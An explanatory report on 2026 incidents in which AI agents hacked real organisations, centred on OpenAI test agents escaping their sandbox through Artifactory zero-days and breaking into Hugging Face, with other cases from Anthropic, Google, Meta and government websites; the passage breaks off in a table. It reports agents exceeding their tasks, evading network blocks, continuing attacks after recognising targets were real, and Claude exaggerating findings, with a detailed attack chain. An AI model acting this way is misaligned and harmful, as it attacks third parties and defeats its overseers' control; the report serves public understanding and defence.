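# Are attacks by AI agents a new kind of threat, or familiar attacks at greater speed?

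## What does it mean to call an AI attack new?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations, in several cases while the companies that built them were testing them. AI agents are language models that plan and act through software tools over many steps without a person approving each one. Specialists disagree about whether this is a new kind of threat or a familiar one at greater speed. The consultant Michael Morgenstern says that "None of these attacks are new" (Sabin, 2026, *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*). Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, called its own case "different from anything we had handled before" after agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into its systems in July (Tuquero, 2026, *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*).

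These two remarks are compatible. Morgenstern was talking about methods, and he added that one person with AI can now run them at scale. Hugging Face was describing a whole intrusion, which it believed an autonomous program had carried out. Much of the dispute comes from people using "new" for different things, so it helps to separate the parts of an attack before asking which of them have changed.

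### A leaked key and a database

Larchfield, an invented company, sells dental supplies and has twelve employees, including a part-time programmer. Its database holds the orders and bank details of nine hundred dental practices. One evening the programmer posts some code on a public website to ask for help with it, forgetting that the code contains a key, a long string of characters that one program uses to prove to another that it is allowed access. Larchfield now has an *exposed credential*, which is a password, key or token left where outsiders can find it.

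The key opens an ordinary account on a test machine, not the database. The machine runs a reporting program that nobody has updated for a year. That program has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. This one lets anyone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. The program's maker disclosed the flaw ten months ago, so it is a *known vulnerability*. The maker published a fix the same day, but Larchfield never installed it.

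The intruder moves from the test machine to the database server, which accepts commands from the test machine's administrator without a password. This is also a vulnerability, but Larchfield created it when it set up the server, so no software maker is at fault. Moving from the first compromised machine to others in the same network is called *lateral movement*. The key, the unpatched program and the server's passwordless access together form an *attack chain*, a series of weaknesses used one after another to reach a target that none of them would open alone. Larchfield could have protected its database by fixing any one of the three.

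Suppose instead that the maker of the reporting program did not know about the flaw when the intruder used it. Such a flaw is called a *zero-day*, and Larchfield would have had no fix to install. The flaw might still belong to a familiar class. For example, the program might treat text that a user typed into a form as instructions, a mistake programmers have been making for decades. Larchfield could still have stopped the intruder by cancelling the leaked key.

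Larchfield's programmer opens files from strangers in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to keep running code away from other systems. Some sandboxes isolate code better than others. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* reports that the security company Check Point found a fault in the sandbox where ChatGPT runs code. The sandbox blocked ordinary outbound web traffic but allowed the lookups that turn a website's name into an address, and Check Point showed that those lookups could carry data out and instructions in. OpenAI fixed the fault in February 2026, and nobody found evidence that an attacker had used it.

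An *AI agent* runs a model in a loop. The model receives a goal, proposes an action, gets the result back and proposes the next action. A surrounding program called a harness passes these messages back and forth and can restrict what the model may do. The security writer Bruce Schneier argues in Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) that a smaller model in a better harness can match a leading one. If so, knowing which model an agent uses is a poor guide to what the agent can do.

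A *capability evaluation* tests the limits of what a model can do, and laboratories sometimes run it with the model's refusals reduced. OpenAI's agents were undergoing one in July. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that the test measured whether models could exploit known vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI had loosened the safeguards that normally block dangerous hacking. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told the magazine that the field has run such tests for years. A product with its safeguards switched on may behave quite differently from a model tested this way.

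A *threat model* is a structured account of who or what might cause harm, by which routes, and which defences come first. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* lists four questions that practitioners commonly start from: what the organisation is building or running, how it might fail or be attacked, which countermeasures to take, and whether those were sufficient. Larchfield's owner answers the second question by listing a dishonest employee and criminals who want bank details, because she can't think of anyone else with a reason to attack a dental wholesaler.

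### Five respects in which an attack can be new

In the most demanding sense, an attack is new if it gets in, or moves around, by exploiting a kind of weakness that defenders have not met before. Few specialists claim to have seen this. Jack Cable, co-founder of the security company Corridor, who helped investigate the agents' activity on government websites, told Sabin that the models are largely exploiting classes of vulnerability that defenders have known about for decades. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said that the agent in the July intrusion had invented no wholly new method, but stood out for how it combined several vulnerabilities and kept going.

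A flaw can be new even when it belongs to a known class, as with the zero-day at Larchfield, and AI is already helping to find new flaws. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that the AI company XBOW submitted over 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months to HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (2026) reports that attackers exploited more than 20 zero-days in August 2026, up from an average of about eight a month a year earlier. That rise is consistent with AI finding more flaws, but a monthly count can't establish who or what found them.

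An attack might also be called new because of its speed, scale or cost. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes an espionage group that used agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike, the security company that tracked the group, confirmed that the group had broken into nine of them and stayed active there, so the campaign's growth is much clearer in its targets than in its known successes. The security company Kaspersky investigated a separate campaign against educational institutions, in which people broke in by hand, spent a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed an agent, it secured its foothold within two minutes and spent about five hours mapping the network. A few days later it needed less than an hour to move between machines, collect passwords and export a database.

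The cost is harder to determine. In one intrusion by the espionage group, the planning agents read roughly 1.4 billion tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, but an attacker doesn't necessarily pay for that usage. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes an agent designed to run on other people's AI services, through stolen keys or unprotected machines, so that the victims pay. Symantec's researchers found no novel technique in it either, but they thought the combination mattered because it lowers the skill an attacker needs.

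An attack can also be new, to varying degrees, in who directs it. In the two campaigns that Help Net Security describes, people chose the targets and the model chose the commands, and in the espionage case the operator stepped in at decision points. The agent that Symantec describes was designed to take up to 100,000 malicious actions without approval. The researchers caught its instructions in a decoy system that did not run the attacker's tools, so they learned what its makers intended but not how well it worked. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. In *When the attacker has no human left to catch*, Richard Werner, a consultant at the security company Trend Micro, calls that case "Old lesson, new attacker" and blames weaknesses in how the platform processed data.

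An attack's purpose is a separate question from who chooses its steps. The espionage group let a model choose the steps, but the aim was still to steal secrets. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because it might hold something useful for their test, so Infosecurity Magazine calls it a shortcut rather than the target. Schneier compares such behaviour to a genie granting a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. He thinks it will recur because people can't state a goal in ordinary language without leaving something out. In a more modest case from Sabin's article, an agent asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security flaws as another way to reach the records.

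Larchfield can show how an attack may be new in one of these respects but not in another. Suppose the same intrusion happens three times, with the same key, the same unpatched program and the same trusting server. The first time, a thief types every step himself over a weekend. The second time, a thief gives an agent a list of four hundred small wholesalers and asks for bank details, and he learns that Larchfield exists only when its file arrives. The third time, there is no thief. A market research firm asks an agent what dentists pay for a certain filling material. The agent finds Larchfield's prices behind a login page, comes across the key in the public code, and continues from there to the database.

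| | Thief at a keyboard | Thief with an agent | Agent on an errand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class of technique | Old | Old | Old |
| Particular flaw | Old, with a fix available | Old, with a fix available | Old, with a fix available |
| Speed, scale and cost | A weekend for one company | Minutes each for hundreds of companies | Minutes for one company |
| Who directs it | The thief chooses each step | The thief sets the goal, the agent chooses the steps | The client sets a harmless goal, and nobody orders an intrusion |
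| Purpose | Money | Money | A price list |

The errand uses an old technique, but who directs it is new. Larchfield's logs might show the same steps in the same order all three times, and cancelling the key would have prevented all three. The owner, though, listed only people with a reason to want her data, which leaves out an agent looking up the price of a filling. The police would also have no thief to look for.

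### Two views that evidence could count against

The *conventional-attack view* is that the agents used familiar methods and that familiar defences remain the answer. The second claim does not follow from the first, because a familiar method may still get past a familiar defence if the attack moves faster than anyone can respond. An intrusion through a class of weakness that nobody had catalogued would count against the first claim. The second would be seriously challenged if agents broke into an organisation that had cancelled its old keys, installed its fixes, closed its exposed services and limited access, and a competent human team would have failed to get in. A single zero-day would prove little, because human attackers find those too.

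The *alien-intellect view* is that the attacker's reasoning, aims or coordination differ from a human's in ways that make the threat new. People made similar comparisons before the incidents. SmarterX recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-4 "an alien intelligence" in 2023. The newsletter Forward Future likened the discovery of what OpenAI's agents had done to finding life on Mars. Reuben Koh offers a more testable version in The Business Times' *‘Not how humans act’*, where he says he can recognise AI agents at work in a network because "no human would do it that way".

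If experienced investigators could not tell agents from people in a blind review of the logs, that would count against Koh's version. The part of the view about aims faces a different objection. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Tuquero that such an agent is essentially no different from a chess program that beats him, because both are pursuing their objectives. His comparison allows for strange moves, which chess programs often make, but it counts against the idea that the attacker has motives of its own.

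On this view, the difference must also matter to a defender, and some differences help the defender. Snehal Antani, who runs the security company Horizon3, says in Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps* that AI attackers went for planted decoys such as fake passwords 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert humans, usually after noting that the decoy looked like a trap. Horizon3 did the research and sponsored the interview, so the figures need an independent check. If they are right, AI attackers differ from human ones in a way that makes them easier to catch.

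It is possible to accept much of both views, as SANS Internet Storm Center does: "The techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The disagreement over what to do is harder to resolve. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* finds that security practitioners have mostly blamed the incidents on companies that skipped basic precautions, while AI safety researchers have mostly seen a crisis of alignment, the work of making a model's behaviour match what people intend. Someone who blames the companies would start by fixing the sandbox and the keys, but someone who sees an alignment crisis expects such repairs to fall short as the models improve.

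### New and dangerous are separate questions

An old method can do great damage. In the espionage campaign, the operator gave the agent a 2022 file containing authentication keys for a Greek government body's mail server. The body had probably not changed the keys since, and the agent used them to pose as an administrator and read officials' mail. Similarly, Larchfield's customers would lose their bank details whether the flaw was ten months old or previously unknown.

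A new kind of attack can also do little damage. The July intrusion was new in who directed it and in its purpose, but the damage Hugging Face first disclosed was limited to several credentials and a small set of internal datasets. Tuquero reports that in August a man asked his AI assistant to book him a gym class. The assistant booked him into classes several weeks further ahead than the gym was supposed to allow, and removed a stranger from a waiting list to move the man up a place.

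## What did OpenAI's agents do to Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI escaped their sandbox and broke into the machines that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. OpenAI followed in August with a technical report that goes back to the spring and times the main events to the minute. JFrog, which makes the software the agents escaped through, published a third account, *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026). Each company has a reputation to protect, but the three accounts agree on the order of events. The published numbers sometimes differ, mostly because the people giving them were counting different things.

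### Training runs in May and June

OpenAI keeps many of its agents without internet access during training, but they still need to install software. So it ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's storage service for software packages, which fetched packages from the internet and passed them to the agents. The agents shared one set of credentials for Artifactory, which let them add files as well as read them.

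*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, begins with a training run on 7 May. The next day, an agent was given a spreadsheet task with links to Google Drive files, which it could not open without internet access. It tried server-side request forgery on Artifactory, which means making a server send a request that the attacker cannot send directly, but the attempt failed. On 26 May, agents used the same kind of attack to reach the internet indirectly, helped by notes they had begun leaving for one another in Artifactory.

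Agents were also using other people's Hugging Face accounts by then. On 13 May, one agent searched the site with a user's access token that was already public. On 26 May, others used six such tokens to create a repository and a relay for web traffic on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this led to the July intrusion, although the July agents got their accounts in much the same way.

According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a second experimental model on 11 June. The model was built to keep working at a task for a long time and was not intended for release. Agents running it later did most of the work in the Hugging Face intrusion. The other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

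OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks from a group at the University of California, Berkeley, and its partners. In each task, a model is given a program with a real vulnerability and must produce a working attack on it. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals because this was a capability evaluation. ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in running OpenAI's version.

On 26 June agents in one of these tests discovered a zero-day in Artifactory. Artifactory returned a valid administrator credential in exchange for a forged one because of a fault in how it checked signatures. The agents then installed add-ons that ran their commands, and over the following week they overloaded the service, which failed late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, blocked the routes the agents had used and told JFrog about the flaw on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July.

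### Out of the sandbox and into other people's accounts

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, an agent reached a public website through the rebuilt Artifactory, which had been running for less than two days. OpenAI had closed one route, but sandboxed agents could still reach Artifactory, and Artifactory could still reach the internet. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, so it went through Artifactory instead. Going through Artifactory required another zero-day, which allowed request forgery, a method the agent of 8 May had already tried.

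JFrog credited the models with finding nine new flaws in Artifactory, according to Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach*, but Willison (2026) counted eight in the release notes for the repaired version. The two may have relied on different notices from JFrog. Both counts cover flaws that OpenAI reported, and the agents may not have needed them all to reach Hugging Face. OpenAI describes at least four that it considers new: the faulty signature check, the July route to the internet, a way to plant a false file in Artifactory's cache, and a deserialisation flaw, in which a program runs instructions hidden in data that it should only unpack. All four belong to classes that security specialists had named long before. Other organisations also run Artifactory, and the Dutch government's cyber security centre passed on news of the repairs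 in NCSC's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in JFrog Artifactory* (2026).

JFrog says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after "the first security event", but doesn't say which event it means. The agents had made themselves administrators of Artifactory on 26 June, ten days before OpenAI reported that flaw. JFrog also says the whole chain of events used 3 million hours of time on GPUs, the processors that run AI models. It doesn't break the figure down, and much of that time presumably went to ordinary training and testing.

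Once on the internet, the agents needed a machine to work from. They found one at Modal, a cloud company, where a customer was running a public copy of CyberGym, an older security test from Berkeley. In a statement to Reuters that Willison (2026) reproduces, Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, said the customer had mistakenly left it open for anyone to run code on. Bubna says the agents did not compromise Modal's own platform. By the evening of 9 July, the agents had full control inside the customer's container, a walled-off space for running a program, and they used it as their base for the rest of the campaign.

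The same day, the agents used a credential from a public archive of leaked text to get into a user's account on a storage platform that OpenAI calls only Organization 1. They stored stolen keys and attack files there. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face and shared them with other agents.

OpenAI doesn't say how many outside accounts its agents used in total. Besides the Organization 1 account and the 14 Hugging Face tokens, its report mentions exposed credentials that agents used to query other services.

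### Inside Hugging Face

OpenAI dates the attack from 8 July, when its agents reached the internet. Hugging Face's record runs from 02:28 on 9 July, the time of the earliest action it could recover from the agents' base at Modal, to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents got nothing out of Hugging Face's production systems until 04:38 on 11 July, so the intrusion itself lasted about two and a half days.

The best-known number, about 17,600 actions, covers the longer period. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, lists 4,914 of those actions on 9 and 10 July, before the agents had broken into the production systems, and another 7,677 on 11 July. The total is a minimum because Hugging Face could count only the actions it recovered.

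The agents got in through Hugging Face's dataset processing. Anyone can upload a dataset to Hugging Face, and programs called workers then open it on the company's machines. Early on 11 July an agent uploaded a dataset built to make the worker return some of its private files, including credentials, an attack known as local file disclosure. In *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, written for the security firm SecureLayer7, Hatagale analyses Hugging Face's timeline and notes that an earlier attempt had failed because it used a web address that was not on Hugging Face's list of addresses datasets could draw on. The list did not restrict access to files already on the machine.

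At 16:07 the same day, an agent ran its own commands on a worker for the first time. It used template injection, in which a program treats submitted text as instructions. Hugging Face apparently did not know about either flaw, so both count as zero-days under the definition used here. OpenAI uses the term only for the flaws in Artifactory.

OpenAI says its agents ran code on 41 workers. Several workers can share a machine, so there may have been fewer than 41 machines. Hatagale counts eleven machines that the agents fully controlled, while OpenAI confirms at least one.

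The agents went from the first worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed as one) in less than 13 hours. Hatagale traces this to a series of misconfigurations. Programs on the workers could obtain the cloud credentials of the machine they ran on. A storage component had permission to create containers anywhere in its cluster, and no rule blocked containers with full access to the underlying machine. Hugging Face had also given one connector credential administrator rights and shared it across clusters. That credential was in a store of secrets that held 136 keys.

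With these keys the agents no longer had to exploit much. They joined the machine at Modal to Hugging Face's private network, which got them past the network-level protection around its source code. They passed commands and results through ordinary public websites, including datasets on Hugging Face. Hatagale considers this one of the most novel parts of the operation, because the agents could switch between so many channels that closing one did not cut them off. Their behaviour on the machines was more familiar. The security company Elastic matched the stages of the intrusion to detection rules it already had in production. However, it did so after Hugging Face had published the timeline, and having a rule doesn't mean someone will act on its alert in time.

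Hugging Face's permissions blocked some of what the agents tried to do. One GPT-5.6 agent took over a worker, obtained its machine's temporary credentials and tried to read the cluster's wider secrets, but the credentials did not allow it. Hatagale adds that in Hugging Face's cloud account the agents ran destructive commands only in a trial mode that changes nothing, and that the account's permissions blocked every real change they attempted.

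### Were the weaknesses ordinary?

| Date | What the agents did | Class of weakness | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Became administrators of Artifactory | Faulty signature check | Zero-day, familiar class |
| 8–9 July | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Request forgery | Zero-day, familiar class |
| 9 July | Set up a base at a Modal customer | No login required | Misconfiguration |
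| 9 July | Stored files in an Organization 1 user's account | Leaked login details | Exposed credential |
| 10 July | Obtained access to Hugging Face user accounts | Tokens in a public dataset | Exposed credential |
| 11 July | Read a worker's private files | Local file disclosure | Zero-day, familiar class |
| 11 July | Ran commands on workers | Template injection | Zero-day, familiar class |
| 11–12 July | Took over machines and clusters | Excessive permissions, shared administrator credential | Misconfiguration |
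| 11–13 July | Entered the private network and copied source code | Long-lived keys stored within reach | Misconfiguration |
| 13 July | Took over Artifactory again | Unsafe deserialisation | Zero-day, familiar class |
| 19 July | Took over a machine at OpenAI | Flaw in the Linux operating system | Known vulnerability |

Hatagale reports that Hugging Face regards the individual weaknesses as ordinary: unsafe dataset processing, exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials. Every row of the table does involve an ordinary class of weakness. But Hugging Face's description covers only its own part of the chain, and "ordinary" can suggest that the company had failed to install updates. No published fix existed for the route out of the sandbox or for either way into Hugging Face. The only flaw that OpenAI identifies as already public is the one in Linux, which the agents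 used on OpenAI's own machines after the intrusion at Hugging Face was over.

Finding a new flaw of a familiar kind still takes skill. JFrog writes that models found routes no human had found, but the flaws were in its own product, so it has some reason to stress how well hidden they were. The agents had also been probing Artifactory for two months.

Fixing the ordinary weaknesses could still have made a large difference. The two zero-days at Hugging Face gave the agents access to individual workers. The agents then reached the clusters and source code using permissions and keys that Hugging Face could have restricted without knowing about either flaw. The refusals that the GPT-5.6 agent met are some evidence that such restrictions work against agents too, but they are weaker evidence about the research model, whose agents got around several obstacles.

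### What the agents took and what they left unaltered

Hugging Face's first notice, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), mentioned a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the agents accessed more than that. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected keys to production databases, cloud accounts, the company's internal messaging platform and dozens of outside services. They also read part of an internal storage area and copied private data connected with security tests, including a 731-megabyte CyberGym file.

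Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets. Shivam's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* describes these as holding the ExploitGym solutions the agents were after. Hugging Face's summary, as quoted by Schneier on Security, is more cautious, saying that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. It also mentions some operational records of customers' search queries.

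OpenAI's agents left part of the stolen material where anyone could find it. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that threat researchers found two public repositories the agents had used for storage. The researchers retrieved 510 files, all uploaded in under nine hours on 11 and 12 July. The files included a cloud credential that still worked for some hours after its upload and a database credential with no expiry date. Any other visitor could have copied these credentials, so the exposure went beyond what the agents themselves did with the data.

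Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, datasets and applications, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. But the agents created containers in Hugging Face's clusters, and on 13 July they modified a private code repository and proposed a change that triggered an automated run of their code. Hugging Face never merged the change into its software.

### How Hugging Face investigated

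Hugging Face uses language models to sort its security alerts, and this system linked the separate signals as signs of an attack. But Hatagale reports that it did not mark the alert as urgent enough to page the on-call staff, so Hugging Face lost time over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day. It also closed the two flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the intrusion to the police.

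Hugging Face used AI models to analyze the attack records, but the commercial models it tried first blocked the work. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hatagale identifies the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Claude Fable and says they refused a large part of the requests.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026) attributes the model's advantage to control rather than performance, because Hugging Face could decide what the model would analyse and keep the stolen credentials in the records on its own machines. GLM-5.2 deciphered most of the files that the agents had encrypted. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It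 advises other companies to have such a model tested and ready before they need it, but says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models.

When it published its first notice on 16 July, Hugging Face still did not know whose model had attacked it.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

Around 26 May a team at OpenAI saw unauthorized internet access and an agent exchanging notes through Artifactory. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert that something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July Artifactory failed, which set off a second alert, and this time responders found that the agents had taken it over. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later.

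No alert led OpenAI to discover the intrusion while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

By then OpenAI's agents had also been attacking the company's own infrastructure. They had planted a false file in Artifactory's cache, though apparently no other program ran it, and on 13 July they stole the key Artifactory uses to sign its credentials. On 19 July agents used the known flaw in Linux to take full control of a machine, moved through the connected systems and gained administrator access to a cluster. They read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud store. OpenAI says that none of this contributed to the Hugging Face intrusion and that customer data was unaffected.

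The activity on 19 July set off the alert that finally led OpenAI to the cause. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them during its own response, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same attack.

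OpenAI therefore made the connection about nine days after its agents first took data from Hugging Face, and a week after they stopped. It announced the incident on 21 July and shut down the research model on 25 July. It now monitors its models' written reasoning with a system that it says would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but it is OpenAI's own judgement in hindsight. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the breach, but the staff who investigated it let the test continue.

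## Do other incidents show the same pattern?

At Hugging Face, agents used familiar classes of weakness in an attack that nobody had ordered. Most other cases with public details also involved familiar weaknesses. The cases differ much more in whether anyone intended the attack. In some, people used agents to attack a victim. In others, people gave agents an exercise or a research question, and the agents tried to enter systems that nobody had told them to enter.

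### Cases where people aimed the agents

In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a Chinese espionage group it labelled GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a few of them. According to Il Foglio's *How AI agents end up running amok (humans are to blame)* (2026), Anthropic said the AI handled 80 to 90 per cent of tactical operations alone, with people selecting the targets.

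Outside researchers doubted that figure when it appeared. Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let other investigators recognise the attack, and some researchers questioned how the spies had got such reliable work from a model that often failed other users. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. The percentage also depends on what counts as an operation. If an agent scans ten thousand addresses and a person makes three decisions, the agent has done nearly all the operations, even though the person's decisions may have determined the outcome.

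In early July 2026, an attacker with suspected links to China launched twelve waves of attacks on Taiwan's government systems, using open-source tools. Starting from a single portal, AI agents mapped 21 connected systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel files. The attacker also found a fault in how the login service checked signatures and used it to leave a way back in. OpenAI's agents had exploited the same class of fault in Artifactory in late June. Taiwan's government confirmed the intrusion in mid-August but did not say who was responsible.

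An agent may attack targets that the person directing it did not choose. Il Foglio describes a session, observed by the security research team Unit 42, in which a model tried to exploit a vulnerability and failed. The model judged the target to be of little value and, though nobody had asked it to change targets, searched popular attack tools on public sites for a better one.

Three more attacks came to light in the autumn. WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026) reports that the European Commission detected one on 22 October and temporarily shut down several applications, most of which it had restored by 19 November. On 25 November Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of its online system for export permits. An attack on Britain's welfare and pensions department in the same week forced services offline. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay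 zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that claimants still could not reach many of the department's online systems on the fifth day.

All three governments say that the attackers used AI, but the public statements do not establish how much of the work the AI did. Canada's statement uses the phrase "AI-enabled tools", which could cover an agent working alone or a person who had a chatbot write some code. Canada did not say whether anyone had stolen information, and it did not link its case to the other two. It said that many of the techniques in such attacks are well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster.

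### Cases where nobody asked for the attack

Anthropic's second disclosure, at the end of July 2026, was about its own tests. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude had reached the open internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation. The tests ran in an environment from Irregular, a company that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. Claude was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to real systems. Claude had instructions to hack, and it assumed the systems it found were part of the exercise.

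The three models involved reacted differently to signs that the targets were real. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that it had reached live systems and kept attacking. Mythos 5, a restricted model that Anthropic sells for cybersecurity work, noted that its actions would be a real attack, but then concluded again that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model concluded that the target was real and stopped, although it too had gone further than Anthropic wanted. The misconfiguration that started the attacks therefore does not explain why Opus 4.7 continued. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

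OpenAI later said its models had reached the public internet through the same type of misconfiguration at Irregular. Meta's models also accessed outside networks during internal evaluations. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes the Anthropic and Meta incidents as apparently smaller in scope than OpenAI's.

The Google case needed the least skill. Qasim Mithani, who runs the security company depthfirst, says in The Straits Times' *Spate of rogue AI hacking points to lack of tech oversight* that Google's Gemini guessed the password to one system and got into two others with publicly listed credentials, which anyone who found them could have used.

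In June an OpenAI agent looking for a health statistic broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, although its task did not involve hacking. It accessed both public and non-public files. The Irish Times' *AI agents are hacking government agencies. It’s ‘really scary’ for cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI's agents also hacked three other Australian organisations. Joel Pearson, a neuroscientist at the University of New South Wales, called the Medicare breach a fairly minor security incident because the data was not personal. OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not report it until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed government address.

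### A search for old divorce records

The case with the most innocent task comes from a study of agents' activity on government websites by Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab in San Francisco, and people from the security company Corridor. On 28 May and 9 June 2026, an agent or agents searched the website of Library and Archives Canada for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026) reports 899 search queries.

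After running into obstacles, the agent put attack code into thirteen of the queries. Khaama Press's *AI Agents Attempted to Hack US and Canadian Government Websites, Researchers Say* lists three techniques. One was SQL injection, in which text typed into a search field reaches the database as a command. Another was cross-site scripting, which makes a web page run an attacker's code. The agent also tried to switch on a debugging mode, which shows programmers a site's inner workings. None of these attempts worked, and the agent obtained nothing that was not already public.

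Transluce told the Canadian government in late September, almost four months after the second batch of queries. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security replied that it had no indication of a breach. Jack Cable of Corridor, a co-author of the report, thought the techniques were rudimentary but told Sabin that "the fact that it was happening at all is quite concerning".

The researchers had only the requests that reached the archive, not the agent's instructions or reasoning, so they had to infer its task from its searches. They did not confidently attribute the activity to OpenAI, though it resembled other activity from the same months that they had linked to the company. The queries still show that whatever was searching for century-old divorces also tried to attack the archive, and nothing in them suggests an interest in security for its own sake.

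Transluce found a similar attempt at the US Department of Education. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a department website while looking for school statistics, and one request contained a basic SQL injection. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026), the statistics they wanted appeared to match a question about school counsellors and race-related bullying in DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of research questions. This suggests someone was training or testing a model on ordinary research. The department found no effect on its services.

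The report also lists cases of agents probing sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five state governments. Much of this was milder than hacking. Some agents got around checks meant to keep bots out, or used websites against their owners' rules. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents interacted unexpectedly with US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, but says it found no sign that they had compromised those systems.

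Agents also edited wikis without authorisation. International Business Times' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Clears Robot Checks* describes how OpenAI agents with read-only access to DseWiki, a German programmers' site, exploited a web request to gain write access. They made more than 15,000 edits in May and June, using the site as a message board. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents made backups. In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents linked to OpenAI had made unauthorised test edits and had tried and failed to break into a public note-taking tool. Readers never saw the edits, but Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026) reports that millions of automated queries from the agents may have contributed to an outage in May.

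### More than 100 organisations

At the start of October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems during training and testing. The figure covers notices sent by 26 September (TechSpot, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026). The recipients include the four Australian government bodies (Zahn, *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*).

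The total could still rise. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still reviewing about 50 petabytes of data and had said this might take months. The Hugging Face intrusion was the most severe incident OpenAI had found so far.

The hundred notices may not all involve break-ins, because OpenAI's phrase, "misaligned agent activity", can include an agent that merely misused a public website. Sabin also mentions tens of thousands of cases that AI companies and researchers are investigating, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts cases in which a model went outside the bounds of its test in any way.

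| Case | Weakness used | Was hacking part of the task? | Who directed it | Harm done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *People aimed the agents* | | | | |
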